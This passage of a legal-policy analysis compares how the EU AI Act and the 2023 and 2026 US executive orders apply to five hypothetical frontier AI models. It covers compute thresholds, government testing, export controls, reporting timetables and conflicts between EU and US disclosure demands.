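Model C is the only one of the five that the revoked order would have covered but neither current text does. Training it would take less than six days on 1,024 H100 chips at the utilisation Meta achieved. C's training compute is high enough for it to count as general-purpose under the Commission's guidelines, which SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) summarises. But C produces only sequences, not language, images or video, so it does not count as general-purpose and cannot be designated under Annex XIII.

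If the developer also trained C to discuss its designs in ordinary language and do a range of other tasks, C could become a general-purpose model. The developer would then have the ordinary documentation and copyright duties, and the Commission could consider designating C as a model with systemic risk. Whether the 2023 order covers C is disputed, because C is over the biology threshold but may not meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

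Model D already has systemic risk under the wording of Article 51, but in practice its developer can wait for the European Commission to designate it. The Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding" (scaffolding is the software and tools around a model). However, the AI Office can test a model for systemic risks only if the model is in the systemic-risk category, so it would arguably have to classify D before testing whether D is dangerous. Until then, officials can study published test results, request information or buy access like any other customer.

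D is also close to the compute threshold. If the developer trains it further after release, using slightly more than a quarter of the original compute, the total will pass 10^25 and the developer will have to notify.

The AI Act treats B much like A, whereas the US framework apparently leaves B out, according to people who described it to Axios. Section 3 of the order has no exception for open models, so if those accounts are wrong, whether the order covers B depends on its hacking score. The US government has considered other tools that could apply to a Chinese version of B. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration looked in 2025 at letting US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered using the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations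 that face export restrictions. Both tools depend on where a model comes from, so neither would cover an equally capable open model from California.

Model E's status is clear only under the 2023 order, which applied whether or not the developer meant to sell the model. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market. Recital 97 of the Act gives some guidance on internal use. The duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If E only summarises staff meetings, it is exempt. If E answers customers' questions in a service that the company sells in the EU, the use is not internal. The case is harder if E writes code and training data for the models that the company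 sells, which is probably the most common situation. A regulator could call that use essential to the product, but no court has decided the question.

Under the 2026 order, the developer can ask whether E is a covered frontier model, since the order refers to models "under development". But the 30 days of government access are counted back from a planned release to trusted partners, and E has no planned release. Export controls could affect E much more. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June would cut off foreign research staff from E. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that the government's reasoning, read broadly, could require licences wherever foreign employees develop or maintain AI infrastructure.

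### How the EU and US approaches differ

Each of the three texts covers a different set of models. The AI Act certainly covers A and B. Biden's 2023 order would have covered A and E, and probably C. The 2026 order probably covers A and D. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that the 2026 order exceeds Biden's in "breadth and reach", because Biden's did not encourage developers to share the models themselves before selling them. The 2026 order does allow officials to examine A more closely, but it is doubtful that it is broader, since E and probably C would have been reportable under Biden's order and may now escape US attention entirely.

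The developer of A has to contact the Commission within two weeks, whereas US law never requires it to contact the government. It can also work out its position under EU rules before it buys any chips. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the EU's public criteria with the classified US benchmark, which officials will presumably keep changing as models improve. The EU system's advantage in predictability largely disappears for D, whose developer cannot predict the outcome in either jurisdiction.

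The different lists of risks would matter if A were mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens. Its position under the AI Act and the 2023 order would not change, because both identify it by compute. The 2026 order would probably no longer cover it. If A's developer had a voluntary agreement with CAISI, CAISI could still test A for biological dangers before or after release.

Only the order is this narrow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that state laws and bills on the largest models consistently cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks, and that most add loss of control. The states still define a catastrophe more narrowly than the EU defines a serious incident. They typically require at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts environmental harm and violations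 of fundamental rights. CSIS concludes that governments increasingly agree on how to govern these models but disagree about which models and harms to cover. That conclusion fits state law better than the 2026 order, under which the government itself tests the model and the developer publishes nothing.

Unlike A's developer, government testers have no product to sell, and the NSA knows from its own work how real attackers operate. But the government testers would test A only at the end, and only for hacking. The developer's tests under the Code start earlier and cover more kinds of risk. A goes through both kinds of test, which is better than either alone. B, which nobody can withdraw once it is released, goes through only the developer's tests under the Code.

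The two governments' sanctions are closer in size than they look. The Commission could fine A's developer up to €600 million. The US order has no fine, but the June export controls kept Fable 5 offline for 18 days. If A brought in half of its developer's €20 billion turnover, the same interruption would cost:

€20 billion ÷ 365 × 18 × ½ ≈ €490 million

Some customers would switch to the developer's older models, so the real loss would be smaller. Even so, an export directive can cost the developer about as much as the largest fine the Commission could impose, and it can take effect without a prior hearing.

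The legal basis for such a directive is much less settled than the Commission's power to fine. Mayer Brown explains that the Commerce Department relied on its authority over emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. It also treated remote use of the model as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would expressly give the department power to control remote access, which suggests that it may not have that power yet. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside, but the government has lifted the controls, which may make it harder to get a ruling.

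Some of these five answers could change sooner than others. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, B would leave the category unless the Commission designated it, and A would stay. Raising the threshold would take at least three months and require a published legal act. The NSA can move its threshold without telling the public, so D could become covered or stop being covered overnight. If a president revoked the 2026 order, its review would end for both A and D, but the export powers would remain.

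### One model, two timetables

The developer of A can use much of the same evidence in the EU and the US. One record of training compute supports the EU notification and shows whether A exceeds the 10^26 threshold in California's law. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including the EU Code and the state laws, and found that all of them include a safety framework, its publication in some form, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. It says they are similar because the same companies and experts worked on several of the texts at once. One well-written framework can therefore serve most purposes, with an annex for each authority. The outside auditor that companies promised under the September accord could also use the framework, although an audit of controls cannot replace the Code's tests of the model.

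CAISI's results might also count in Europe, because as a government body it seems to meet the Code's requirement that external evaluators be independent of the developer. The Commission does not appear to have said whether it would accept CAISI in that role. The developer would also need a written report that it could pass on.

The timetables are harder to combine. Model A would take 148 days to train on 100,000 H100s at Meta's utilisation, so a run starting on 1 January would end in late May. If the developer finished its compute estimate on 31 December, it would have to notify the Commission by 14 January. It would then have until 11 February to approve a safety framework if it did not already have one. If it planned to give A to trusted partners on 1 July, the US government would get access on 1 June at the earliest, four and a half months after the Commission first heard of the model.

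The developer also needs to finish its European tests in June. The month has 22 weekdays, just enough for independent evaluators to get the 20 business days that the Code treats as appropriate. But if the reported limits on employees' access during the US review apply to the developer's own staff and contractors, European testing might have to wait until 1 July, and the 20 business days would then end on 28 July. The developer can avoid most of this delay by agreeing in advance that designated evaluators keep their access, or by having them test a nearly final version in May. If US officials then ask for new safeguards, the developer has to check whether the earlier results still hold.

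The release date can also differ. If one of the trusted partners is an EU company that receives A on 1 July under a commercial arrangement, the developer has probably placed A on the EU market that day. The model report would be due then, even if the public launch is in September.

Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. Under the Code, a developer must file its first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. CSIS lists deadlines of 72 hours under New York's law and 15 days under California's, with California's shortened to 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A developer that collects the facts for the shortest applicable deadline can reuse them for the others.

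### What the developer can show the AI Office

Section 3 of the 2026 order makes government access to a model subject to appropriate "confidentiality" and "nondisclosure requirements", among others. These terms seem meant to stop officials from leaking the developer's secrets. If so, the developer remains free to show its own material to anyone. But the order does not specify whom the terms bind, and the details are presumably in the unpublished framework or in agreements with individual companies.

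Classification is a firmer limit on what developers can share. Officials may share assessments from the hacking test with developers "as appropriate". If the result A's developer receives is classified, the developer cannot lawfully pass it to the Commission without US permission. Yet the Code requires the model report to contain all relevant test results and any available reports by external evaluators. The developer could argue that a report it cannot lawfully share is not "available". That argument would be weaker against a formal request under Article 91, which has no exception for information classified by another government.

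A promise to keep the review itself secret would conflict with the Code. Signatories must state in their safety frameworks whether governments influence the decision to go ahead with a model, so a developer that lets US officials delay model A would have to disclose that.

No developer is known to have withheld evidence from the AI Office because of the 2026 order. Developers can easily reduce the risk, since their own test results do not become classified just because the NSA later reaches the same conclusion. A developer should finish and document its own hacking tests before the US review starts, and keep those records separate from anything officials provide. Before it accepts any US terms, it should ask for a clause that allows disclosure to other regulators.

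Giving EU officials the model is harder than giving them documents. Most of the AI Office's testers would be foreign persons under US law, so a letter like the one in June would bar them unless the developer had a licence. If such a letter covered A when the Commission demanded access under Article 92, the developer would risk an EU fine by refusing and US penalties by agreeing. It could only apply for a licence and ask the Commission for time. An IAPP commentary argues that the directive's effect on foreigners was most likely a by-product of the only legal tool available, rather than an attempt to cut Europe off. This makes a deliberate confrontation less likely, but a developer could still face conflicting demands.

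Something similar has already happened with voluntary access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Claude Mythos 5 in September 2026, more than three months after Anthropic had proposed giving it access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the two sides disagreed for months about the type and scope of access, and that the White House's restrictions also complicated the talks. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch on 3 September. Both developers are American, so US policy cannot explain the whole delay. ENISA obtained its access by negotiation, not through the Commission's powers, although Clubic presents the tests as an early use of the AI Act.

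It is also unclear whether a foreign government can be one of the "trusted partners" that receive a model early. The EU declined to comment on the question in August, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the EU and the United States have since been discussing a technology dialogue that should include the most advanced models. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The talks are therefore more likely to produce an arrangement for licences and access than to change the obligations of A's developer to the AI Office.
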